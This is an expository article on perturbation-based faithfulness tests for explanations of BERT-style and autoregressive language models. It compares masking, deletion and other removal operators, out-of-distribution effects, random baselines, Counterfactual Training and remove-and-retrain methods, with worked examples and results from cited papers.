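# Masking or deleting tokens when testing explanations of masked and autoregressive language models

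## What a perturbation test of an explanation measures

A perturbation test checks an explanation of a language model's output by changing the model's input. The explanation gives each word or word fragment a score for how much it mattered to the output. The tester removes the high-scoring words, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If those words mattered, the output should change. However, the model may handle a text with missing words badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation.

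### Tokens, models and attribution methods

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides of the gap. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, an autoregressive model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying these next-token predictions together:

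$$\Pr(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token in position $i$ of a text of $n$ tokens, and $w_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Masked and autoregressive models can both label a film review as positive or negative. Testers usually remove words from their inputs in different ways, because most autoregressive models lack the token that masked models use for a missing word.

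An attribution method gives each input token a score for its importance to one output. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) changed slightly. Attention methods use the attention weights, which are the proportions in which the model draws on different positions when it updates one of them. Leave-one-out removes each token in turn and records the change in the output. LIME, which appears in many of the experiments below, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results.

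These methods often disagree about the same output, so somebody has to decide which to believe.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. They argue that asking people whether the scores make sense is the wrong test because it measures plausibility. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the scores, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

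They give a made-up case in which explanations help users without being faithful to the model. Suppose that a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would reflect nothing of how the model reached its answer. Such explanations are most dangerous when the stakes are high. For example, a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending may mistake it for the real basis for the prediction.

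Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a search for inputs on which a method goes wrong will always find some. A perturbation test fits this view quite well because it returns a number.

### The test and its formulas

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on the input and note the probability of its prediction.
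2. Score every token with the attribution method.
3. Rank the tokens by score.
4. Remove the top k per cent.
5. Run the model again and compare the new probability of the same prediction with the old one.

The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$, its prediction on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the top-ranked tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester removes those tokens:

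$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps those tokens and removes everything else:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The direction for sufficiency confuses people, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses its sign so that higher is better for both. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the tokens that supposedly drove its prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

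Both scores depend on how many tokens the tester removes. To avoid resting everything on one choice, DeYoung and colleagues average over several. They take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and compute

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \left( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five levels and $r_k$ holds the tokens up to level $k$. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve. The sum starts at $k = 0$, where nothing has gone and the fall is zero, so the formula divides five falls by six. If every one of the five were 0.30, the average would come out at 0.25. Other researchers take a plain mean over the levels, and their figures are not directly comparable.

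DeYoung and colleagues tested explanations of a BERT-based classifier on film reviews and measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention. The methods ranked in the reverse order on agreement with the evidence that people had marked, so attention was the most plausible method even though LIME appeared to be the most faithful.

### An invented example

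In an invented example, a model labels the phrase "not a good film" as negative with probability 0.90. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.10, and deleting "good" lowers it to 0.85. With one token removed, an attribution method that ranks "not" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and one that ranks "good" first has 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.70, so the first method has a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. On these numbers, the first method is far more faithful.

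Leave-one-out removes each token in turn, so it has already run the one-token test. If both use the same kind of removal, leave-one-out must rank first the token whose removal causes the largest fall in the model's score, and no other method can beat it on that test. This is not evidence that leave-one-out explains the model better. Its advantage weakens only when the test removes several tokens at once or removes them in another way.

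"Good" may also deserve more credit than 0.05. The test measured what "good" adds when "not" is present. Without "not", the same word would presumably push the model towards "positive". Scoring tokens one by one makes sense only if their contributions are independent, and negation is one of the clearest cases where they aren't. Jacovi and Goldberg list independence among the assumptions the field relies on, without endorsing it themselves.

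### Lost information and odd text

The probability may fall because the model has lost information it was using, but also because the edited text is unlike the text on which it was trained. Deleting "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not a film", and deleting "a" leaves the ungrammatical "not good film". An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and the model's response to it may be close to arbitrary. The score combines the two effects. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, warn that the odd input may even be the main cause of the fall.

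Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a tester changes the tokens given to a fixed model and its output changes, the new tokens caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. Their concern is that readers may misinterpret the explanation score, because people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. For example, a BERT model might learn to classify single words by sentiment. Replacing the word with a mask token turns every input into the same lone mask, on which the classifier never trained. Its output for that mask depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and every word's explanation score depends on that output.

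Experimental evidence suggests that the effect is large. Hase and colleagues trained some BERT classifiers normally and others on the same data plus a copy of each example with random tokens removed. The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations was 52 points for the ordinary models and 36 for the others. Part of that difference could be genuine, since the second group of models may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the fact that inputs with missing tokens are unfamiliar to the ordinary models, which makes it easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme.

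Hsia and colleagues built a model to exploit the weakness. They placed a second BERT model in front of a BERT classifier and trained it to detect whether a text was complete, consisted only of highlighted tokens, or had lost its highlighted tokens. Complete texts went to the classifier. If a text had lost its highlighted tokens, the system gave the original label a probability of zero. On film reviews with tokens highlighted at random, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, although predictions on complete reviews stayed the same and the highlights were no better than before. Ordinary models are not designed to do this, so the result does not estimate the usual error, but it does prove that a model's reaction to altered text can by itself change the score greatly. The detector worked only because altered texts are easy to tell from real ones.

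The concern is greater for autoregressive models, which are not trained on text with gaps. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) ask whether perturbation tests measure how informative the chosen tokens are or only how well the model handles unnatural text.

### Random baselines and win rates

A partial remedy is to compare the explanation against a random baseline, which runs the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. If removing any two words from a sentence disrupts the model's prediction, removing random pairs will disrupt it too, and the explanation gets credit only for the disruption beyond that. DeYoung and colleagues reported such a baseline, averaged over ten random orderings. On the film reviews, random tokens scored 0.058, so roughly a third of LIME's 0.187 could be obtained without any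 information about the model.

The win rate is the share of random token sets that the explanation's tokens beat under the same kind of removal. To continue the invented example, suppose deleting "a" leaves 0.87 and deleting "film" leaves 0.84. The falls are then 0.80 for "not", 0.06 for "film", 0.05 for "good" and 0.03 for "a". "Not" beats all three other tokens. "Good" beats only "a", a win rate of one in three, so it does worse than a typical random pick despite its small positive score.

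Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use the win rate as their main measure. They compute it on the tokens that remain, so it is a test of sufficiency, and they compare each explanation for an autoregressive model with 50 random sets. In their illustration, an explanation beats 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92 per cent, which they call strong faithfulness. Their formula for statistical significance gives weaker support. It adds one to the number of random sets that did at least as well and divides by one more than the total, which gives 5/51, or about 0.10. A win rate of 92 per cent on a single input with 50 random sets is therefore weak evidence, and a method has to be tested on many inputs.

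How much of the out-of-distribution problem does this solve? Basu and Chakraborty write that matched baselines cancel the artefacts, which is too strong. Suppose, as a simplification, that the fall after removing a set $S$ of $k$ tokens splits into three parts:

$$\Delta(S) = I(S) + c_k + d(S)$$

$I(S)$ is the effect of the lost information, $c_k$ is the disturbance that comes with removing any $k$ tokens, and $d(S)$ is the extra disturbance from removing these particular ones. Subtract the fall for a random set $R$ of the same size from the fall for the explanation's set $r$:

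$$\Delta(r) - \Delta(R) = I(r) - I(R) + d(r) - d(R)$$

The common part $c_k$ is gone, but the particular part remains and can matter a good deal. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves natural English, while deleting "a" leaves broken English. An attribution method that favoured words whose absence breaks the grammar could therefore beat random sets without finding what the model relied on.

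### Perturbation operators

The size of both kinds of disturbance depends on the perturbation operator, the rule for removing a token's information. Hase and colleagues call it the "Replace function", and Basu and Chakraborty the "intervention operator". The choice can change which explanations look faithful. The main operators are these:

- Masking puts a mask token in the token's place, so that the input keeps its length; Hase and colleagues call this "Mask Token".
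- Deletion cuts the token out, so that the input becomes shorter and later tokens move up; it is "Slice Out" in Hase and colleagues and "erase" in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh.
- A filler token, such as padding or the unknown-word token, serves as a blank in a model that never learned to read it as one; Basu and Chakraborty call two versions "Mask-PAD" and "Mask-UNK".
- Zeroing keeps the position but sets the token's embedding to all zeros, the "Zero Vector" of Hase and colleagues.
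- Attention blocking leaves the token in place but prevents other positions from attending to it; the names are "Attention Mask" in Hase and colleagues and "att-zero" in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh.
- Replacement puts other words in the gap, either from different examples in the dataset ("Retrieval Infill" in Basu and Chakraborty) or from a second language model; "Marginalize", in Hase and colleagues, combines the predictions over many such fillings.

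## How masked and autoregressive models treat a missing token

A mask token can represent a missing word only if the model has learned to use it that way, which depends on the model's training objective. Deleting the word doesn't require this training, but it leaves no sign that a word was removed.

### The two training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. For an autoregressive model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of its next-token probabilities:

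$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

For a masked language model, the training procedure first chooses a set of positions $M$ and alters the text there, which gives a corrupted text $\tilde{w}$. The model then has to recover the original tokens at those positions:

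$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \log \Pr(w_i \mid \tilde{w})$$

An autoregressive model always predicts from intact text, whereas a masked model predicts from corrupted text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that without this corruption, a model that reads in both directions could find each answer in its own input. Autoregressive training doesn't need a mask token to hide the answer, because the next token is not yet in the context.

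### How BERT learns to read a mask

BERT's training procedure selects 15 per cent of the token positions at random. It replaces the token at each selected position with the mask token (MASK) 80 per cent of the time and with a random token 10 per cent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10 per cent. In a text of 512 tokens, this is about 61 masks, 8 random tokens and 8 unchanged ones. *BERT* gives the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" selected. The model usually receives "my dog is MASK", but sometimes "my dog is apple" or the original sentence, and in each case it has to predict "hairy".

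BERT's pretraining uses random and unchanged tokens as well as masks because masks never appear when developers later fine-tune the model for a task such as classifying reviews. If every selected position held a mask, the model could fail to learn useful representations of ordinary words. With the mixture, it might have to predict any word in the text, so it has to maintain a useful representation of every word.

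The split made little difference to accuracy on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin and colleagues measured 84.2 per cent with the standard split, 84.3 per cent when they used the mask every time, and 83.6 per cent when they used only random tokens. A model trained with only random tokens would classify almost as well but would have no trained mask token for testers to use.

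The mask token has the same embedding whatever word it hides, so the model can lower its loss at a mask only by using the surrounding text. The best it can do is give each candidate word the probability with which it occurs in such a context. A fairly direct inference from this objective is that the mask in effect means "some word belongs here".

A mask shows that a word is missing, whereas deletion leaves no gap, and this difference affects how to interpret a test result. In "the film was a complete waste of MASK", the context makes "time" almost certain, so masking it removes very little information. The model's output may barely change even if the model was using that word, so a small change can mean that the word was redundant.

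Each mask stands for exactly one token. BERT's tokeniser splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less", and BERT's training masks such pieces without regard to word boundaries. Masking the whole word leaves two masks, which show that the missing text was two tokens long.

BERT's pretraining selects 15 per cent of tokens for prediction and replaces 80 per cent of those with masks, so about 12 per cent of a training text is masked. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that a perturbation test may mask anything from none of the text to all of it, and that fine-tuning has probably made the model worse at handling masks. The 15 per cent rate is a convention. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that models the size of the larger BERT did better on standard language tasks with a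 rate of 40 per cent. Even a rate of 80 per cent preserved 95 per cent of performance after fine-tuning. Two masked language models may therefore differ greatly in how much heavily masked text they saw in training.

### Why autoregressive models lack a trained blank

The autoregressive loss has no term for a context with a missing word. A developer can add a mask token to the vocabulary, but its embedding starts as arbitrary numbers, and if the token never occurs in the training text, the model never learns how to respond to it. Some models use the same embedding table for input and output. Training them does change the unused embedding, because each prediction lowers the probability of the tokens that did not come next, but this only teaches the model to avoid producing the mask token.

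In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise a central objection to explaining autoregressive models, which is that these models are not trained with a token that represents missing input. They count a removal-based explanation as faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the explanation uses, and ordinary next-token training does not usually meet that condition. They work at Guide Labs, which built a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in the argument, but it does follow from the training loss.

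They built their tokeniser from cl100k_base, an encoding in OpenAI's tiktoken library. They kept its end-of-text token but had to add a mask token for their training method.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also had to train autoregressive models to use a mask token before the models could fill in blanks. They added the token to GPT-J and two Pythia models, then fine-tuned them for eight epochs (passes through the training data) on examples with between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens masked. Each example contained the masked text, then a label such as "positive", and then the complete text, so the model had read the words on both sides of each gap before it wrote the complete version.

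A mask entry in a model's vocabulary does not prove that the model's training text contained mask tokens. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh put mask tokens into film-review sentences, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b gave nearly all of the altered sentences an abnormally low probability. Unless the developer provides evidence that the training text contained the token, it is safer for testers to treat a mask entry in Gemma or another open model as a filler token.

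### What deletion changes inside a transformer

Both kinds of model are usually transformers, which turn each token into a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. At each attention step, the model compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from the positions it can attend to. These comparisons determine the attention weights, which add up to one. BERT can attend to tokens on both sides of a position, while an autoregressive model can attend only to that position and those before it.

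Deleting a token removes its key, so its share of the attention goes to other positions. Write $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d$ for the deleted position. If nothing else about the comparisons changed, the new weights would be

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{id}}$$

Deleting a token with an attention weight of 0.20 would increase every other weight by a quarter. A mask token has its own key, so it still receives some of the attention.

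In practice the comparisons do change, partly because deletion moves the later tokens. How much this matters depends on how the model represents position. BERT learns one vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's embedding, and GPT-2 does much the same. Deleting the tenth token of a 200-token review therefore changes the input vectors of all 190 tokens after it.

Llama and Gemma use rotary position encodings instead. These rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the comparison depends only on the distance between the two:

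$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i} k_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $R$ is the rotation for the position or distance in its subscript. If the tester deletes the tenth token, tokens 50 and 60 remain ten steps apart, while tokens 5 and 60 are now 54 steps apart instead of 55. A single deletion shortens any distance by at most one step, but deleting half the tokens at random roughly halves the distances between those that remain.

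These shifts can change the output, although they alone do not make the input out-of-distribution, since the model was trained on texts of many lengths. In an autoregressive model, deleting a token leaves the vectors for all earlier tokens unchanged in every layer, whereas in BERT it can change the vectors for every remaining token.

If a tester deletes "good" from "not a good film", the model receives the same input as if someone had typed "not a film", with no sign that a word was removed.

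### One sentence under both operators

The table shows the differences side by side. It counts each word as one token and leaves out any special tokens the model adds at the ends of the input.

| | Original | "Good" masked | "Good" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | not a good film | not a MASK film | not a film |
| Length | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Position of "film" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from "not" to "film" | 3 | 3 | 2 |
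| Token before "film" | good | MASK | a |

Because BERT was trained on masks, it can treat the masked version as a sentence with an unknown word before "film", such as "good", "bad" or "great", which "not" still negates. After deletion, the sentence denies that something is a film at all, which is a different and rather strange claim.

For an autoregressive model, masking keeps the positions intact but puts an untrained vector in the third one, which then affects "film" and everything after it through attention. Deletion avoids this because the model was trained on all the remaining tokens. It replaces $\Pr(\text{film} \mid \text{not, a, good})$ with $\Pr(\text{film} \mid \text{not, a})$, the kind of prediction the model was trained to make, although this particular context may be rare.

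When "not" is the word removed, deletion leaves "a good film", which is plainly positive. Masking leaves "MASK a good film", where the hidden word could be "not", "what" or "such". In the earlier invented example, deleting "not" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.90 to 0.10. If masking it lowered the probability only to 0.40, because a negative reading is still possible, the same explanation of the same model would have a comprehensiveness of 0.80 under deletion and 0.50 under masking.

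Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion measures how the model responds to a text without the word, while masking measures how it responds when a word is present but its identity is hidden. The difference is large for "not" because deleting it reverses the meaning of the text.

### Whether models detect omitted text

Deletion leaves no marker, but a capable model might still detect that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 language models. It removed about 10 per cent of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list what was missing. The benchmark has 4,302 tasks, with an average input of about 5,000 tokens.

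They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences but 30.9 on code changes. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3 and Mixtral 8x7B 14.7. A simple program could solve every task by comparing the two versions line by line.

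The models were much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems instead of removing lines, all three models they tested scored about 99.5. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention explains the difference, because inserted text has keys that the model can attend to and omitted text has none.

To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The average scores rose for all three models:

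| Model | No placeholder | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The result fits the attention hypothesis but does not establish it. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals where each gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, overstates the result by treating the experiment as confirmation. It also points out that, in practice, an evaluator looking for omissions cannot insert placeholders without already knowing where the omissions are. This limit does not apply to a tester who removes tokens on purpose, because the tester knows where they were.

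Newer models have since replaced the ones AbsenceBench tested and may do better, but some more recent evidence suggests that the difficulty remains. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested language models on reviewing lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching wrong entries than missing ones. A frontier model looked more balanced, but on lists with a known complete answer, its rate of detecting missing entries was statistically indistinguishable from its false alarm rate.

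A perturbation test gives the model even less information than AbsenceBench does, because the model never sees the original text. This suggests that an autoregressive model will often process a shortened input as if it were complete. Deletion can still cause problems, because the shortened text may be out-of-distribution.

The placeholder results also qualify the claim that autoregressive models have no training on blanks. Ordinary text includes worksheets with underscores and transcripts with notes about missing passages, so a model can learn what a written blank means. It can't learn the meaning of an unused mask token this way, because the token doesn't appear in the training text. However, *AbsenceBench* measured whether placeholders help a model find gaps, and a placeholder that helps with that might still distort a classification.

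### Text generators with a trained mask

Some models that generate text also have a trained mask. Masked diffusion language models, for example, start from masked positions and replace the masks with words, often several at a time.

Their training resembles BERT's with a variable masking rate. For each example, the procedure draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The model then predicts the hidden tokens:

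$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\frac{1}{|M_t|} \sum_{i \in M_t} \log \Pr(w_i \mid \tilde{w}_t) \right]$$

Here $M_t$ is the set of masked positions, $\tilde{w}_t$ is the text with those positions masked, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, noise levels and random choices of mask. If $t$ is drawn uniformly from its range, training masks half of the tokens on average, and sometimes nearly all of them. A test that masks 50 per cent of a text is therefore much closer to this model's training than to BERT's.

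Guide Labs' Steerling-8B works this way. It divides a text into blocks and draws a separate noise level for each one. Attention runs in both directions within a block but only backwards between blocks, as in an autoregressive model. A model that reads mostly from left to right can therefore also have a trained mask, provided its training objective included masks.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use the mask for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares each token with a baseline meant to represent missing information. The method moves from the baseline to the token's real embedding in $S$ small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

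$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (e_i - e_{\text{mask}})^\top \nabla_{e^{(s)}} \ell_y, \qquad e^{(s)} = e_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}(e_i - e_{\text{mask}})$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the token's importance score, $e_i$ is its embedding, $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the mask's embedding, and $\ell_y$ is the model's score for the output token $y$. The mask was chosen as the baseline because Steerling was trained to treat it as missing information, whereas an autoregressive model has no embedding with that meaning.

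The choice of baseline is sound, but the claim that the model trained on every state along the path goes too far. In training, each position held either a word or a mask, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of the path match the training inputs. A perturbation test that replaces the word outright with the mask uses only those two ends.

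## Testing a masked language model with the mask token

BERT and RoBERTa classifiers keep the mask token from their pretraining, so a tester can use it to remove words from their inputs without inventing a placeholder. The test scores are trustworthy only if the classifier still treats a mask as a missing word, even when masks fill most of the text. Ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure this. The tester can avoid this problem by training new models for each test, or by training the classifier on masked texts from the start.

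### The procedure

The test follows the usual five steps, from running the model on the full input to comparing the probabilities, and uses masking as the operator. Before scoring the tokens, the tester excludes the special tokens that the model adds at the ends of the input and between texts, since these should not be masked. The tester then replaces each top-ranked token with one mask token. The tester also masks random sets of the same size as a baseline, repeats the test at several levels of masking and averages the results over many inputs.

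Some inputs have two parts, such as a question and a passage. Hase and colleagues never mask the question, because the model needs it to determine how to use the passage. Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 work on RoBERTa, also mask only one text of each pair. The model must still be able to attend to the mask tokens. Software usually keeps a list of padding positions for the model to ignore, and if the masked positions end up on that list, the test becomes one of attention blocking.

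Papers don't all use the same names for the two scores, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which uses both scores as a sanity check on BERT and the newer ModernBERT, reverses DeYoung and colleagues' names. It calls the change after removing the top tokens "sufficiency" and the change after removing everything else "comprehensiveness".

### Why the mask token is not enough

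A perturbation test may mask far more of a text than pretraining did, and fine-tuning makes the mismatch worse because the classifier's loss doesn't penalise changes that ruin its handling of masks. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label. A statistical test found less evidence of this problem on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They suspect that BoolQ's 7,542 training examples were too few to completely erase the model's ability to handle masks.

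*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when the tokens of a phrase, "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review, are replaced one by one in order of importance score.

| Tokens replaced so far | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% |
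| beautiful, images, solemn, the | 86.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, the, and | 94.8% |

With only the word "words" left, the classifier was almost as confident as at the start. Comprehensiveness would be 27.4 points after three replacements and 4.3 after five, even though the five include the same three words. Crothers and colleagues used the unknown-word token rather than the mask token, so the example shows how an encoder responds to a filler. A mask might have worked better, at least in the first few steps.

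Their toxic-comment classifiers show that a model's response to nearly blank text can be arbitrary. The BERT and RoBERTa versions were about equally accurate, and roughly 91 per cent of the comments were harmless. As the important tokens were removed, the RoBERTa classifier's prediction never changed for 86 per cent of the comments, compared with only 9 per cent for the BERT classifier. The most likely explanation is that one model labels a blank comment harmless and the other labels it toxic, which is a good reason not to compare scores between models.

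### Five operators on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues ran an early comparison to find which operator disturbs a classifier least. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers, each with a different random seed, on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the task in SST-2 is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because the operators removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar each operator made the input.

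The mask token and attention blocking performed best. The table shows the largest accuracy lead, in percentage points, of the better of these two over the third-best operator.

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention blocking. Averaging over words that a second model had filled in often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best operator. Hase and colleagues show the fall in accuracy at each level of removal only as box plots. The figures they quote are the largest gaps at any level, so the usual gap is smaller.

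The result for filled-in words is weaker evidence against that operator than it seems, because the comparison was unequal. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens for each input and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. They used only one set when filling in words because the process was so slow. Ten versions of a sentence, each missing different words, together show far more of the sentence than one version does.

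Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is to the model. Deletion removes information about how many tokens are missing and where, so some of its disadvantage on RoBERTa could come from that loss rather than from unfamiliar input. But zero embeddings and masks both preserve length and position, so these are unlikely to explain the 10-point gap between them.

### Counterfactual Training

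Hase and colleagues use the term Counterfactual Training for extra training on inputs with missing tokens. Each added copy of an example keeps the original label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. They create these copies with the same operator that the test later uses.

Keeping the label makes sense even for a review that has lost 95 per cent of its words, when the remaining words may not show whether it was positive, because the model is trained on many such fragments. If 60 per cent of the reviews behind similar fragments were positive, the model can lower its loss by giving "positive" a probability of about 0.60. A perturbation test needs predictions like this, based on the evidence that is left.

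Counterfactual Training raised BERT's accuracy on altered SNLI inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between operators. The only significant difference Hase and colleagues report was 2.23 points, between zero embeddings and attention blocking with 80 per cent of the tokens removed. So a zero vector was a bad blank for ordinary classifiers because they had never trained on it. Hase and colleagues recommend only the mask token or attention blocking for an ordinary classifier, but also recommend deletion for one with Counterfactual Training. They compared operators after this training on only one model and one dataset.

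Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical trial reports, and accuracy did not fall on a fact-checking dataset.

Counterfactual Training can also change which explanation method looks better. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. On ordinary BERT classifiers, Anchors had a sufficiency score of 11.9 and LIME 20.0, where lower is better. After Counterfactual Training, LIME did better, scoring 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. The two kinds of classifier may rely on somewhat different words, but a tester who saw only the scores from ordinary classifiers would have chosen Anchors with some confidence.

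The training copies have random tokens removed, but a test removes the tokens an explanation selected. Matching the two exactly would require explaining every example during training, which could take up to a thousand times as many runs of the model. To save compute, Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last pass through the data, but the resulting models seemed less robust than those trained on random removal. Another group trained GPT-2 on a similar principle at about the same time.

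### Removing and retraining

An older remedy is to train new classifiers for the test and leave the original unchanged. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this for images as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the explanations are faithful, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are removed at random.

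They argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. They replaced a random 90 per cent of each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original model's accuracy dropped from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new models trained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

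Hooker and colleagues showed the same thing more clearly with a small artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried any information. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

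However, retraining shows what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may not be what the original model used. The 63.53 per cent could come partly from pixels that the original didn't use. Hooker and colleagues accept that they are testing a different model, but reply that if accuracy falls, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help when accuracy stays high, because the data may be redundant. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", a new model can learn to use either word without the other.

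In 2022, Madsen and co-authors introduced a recursive form of ROAR for text to deal with redundancy. The tester masks the tenth of the tokens ranked most important, retrains the model, explains the new model's predictions on the masked texts, masks another tenth, and repeats. If a text contains both "dull" and "tedious", "tedious" can rank highly in the next explanation once "dull" is masked.

In their later paper, Madsen and colleagues list three faults in both versions, the most obvious being the amount of computation required. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models for each setting, for a total of more than a thousand training runs. The recursive form also requires recomputing the explanations for the whole training set at every step.

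Retraining can also leak the correct label. The tester explains the correct label of each training example, so the choice of tokens to mask depends on that label. Suppose the masked tokens are adjectives in positive reviews and words like "never" in negative ones. A new model could then learn to classify reviews from the mask positions alone. Its accuracy would stay high, so a good explanation would look poor. Madsen and colleagues think this leakage is why recursive ROAR's results rise and fall as masking increases.

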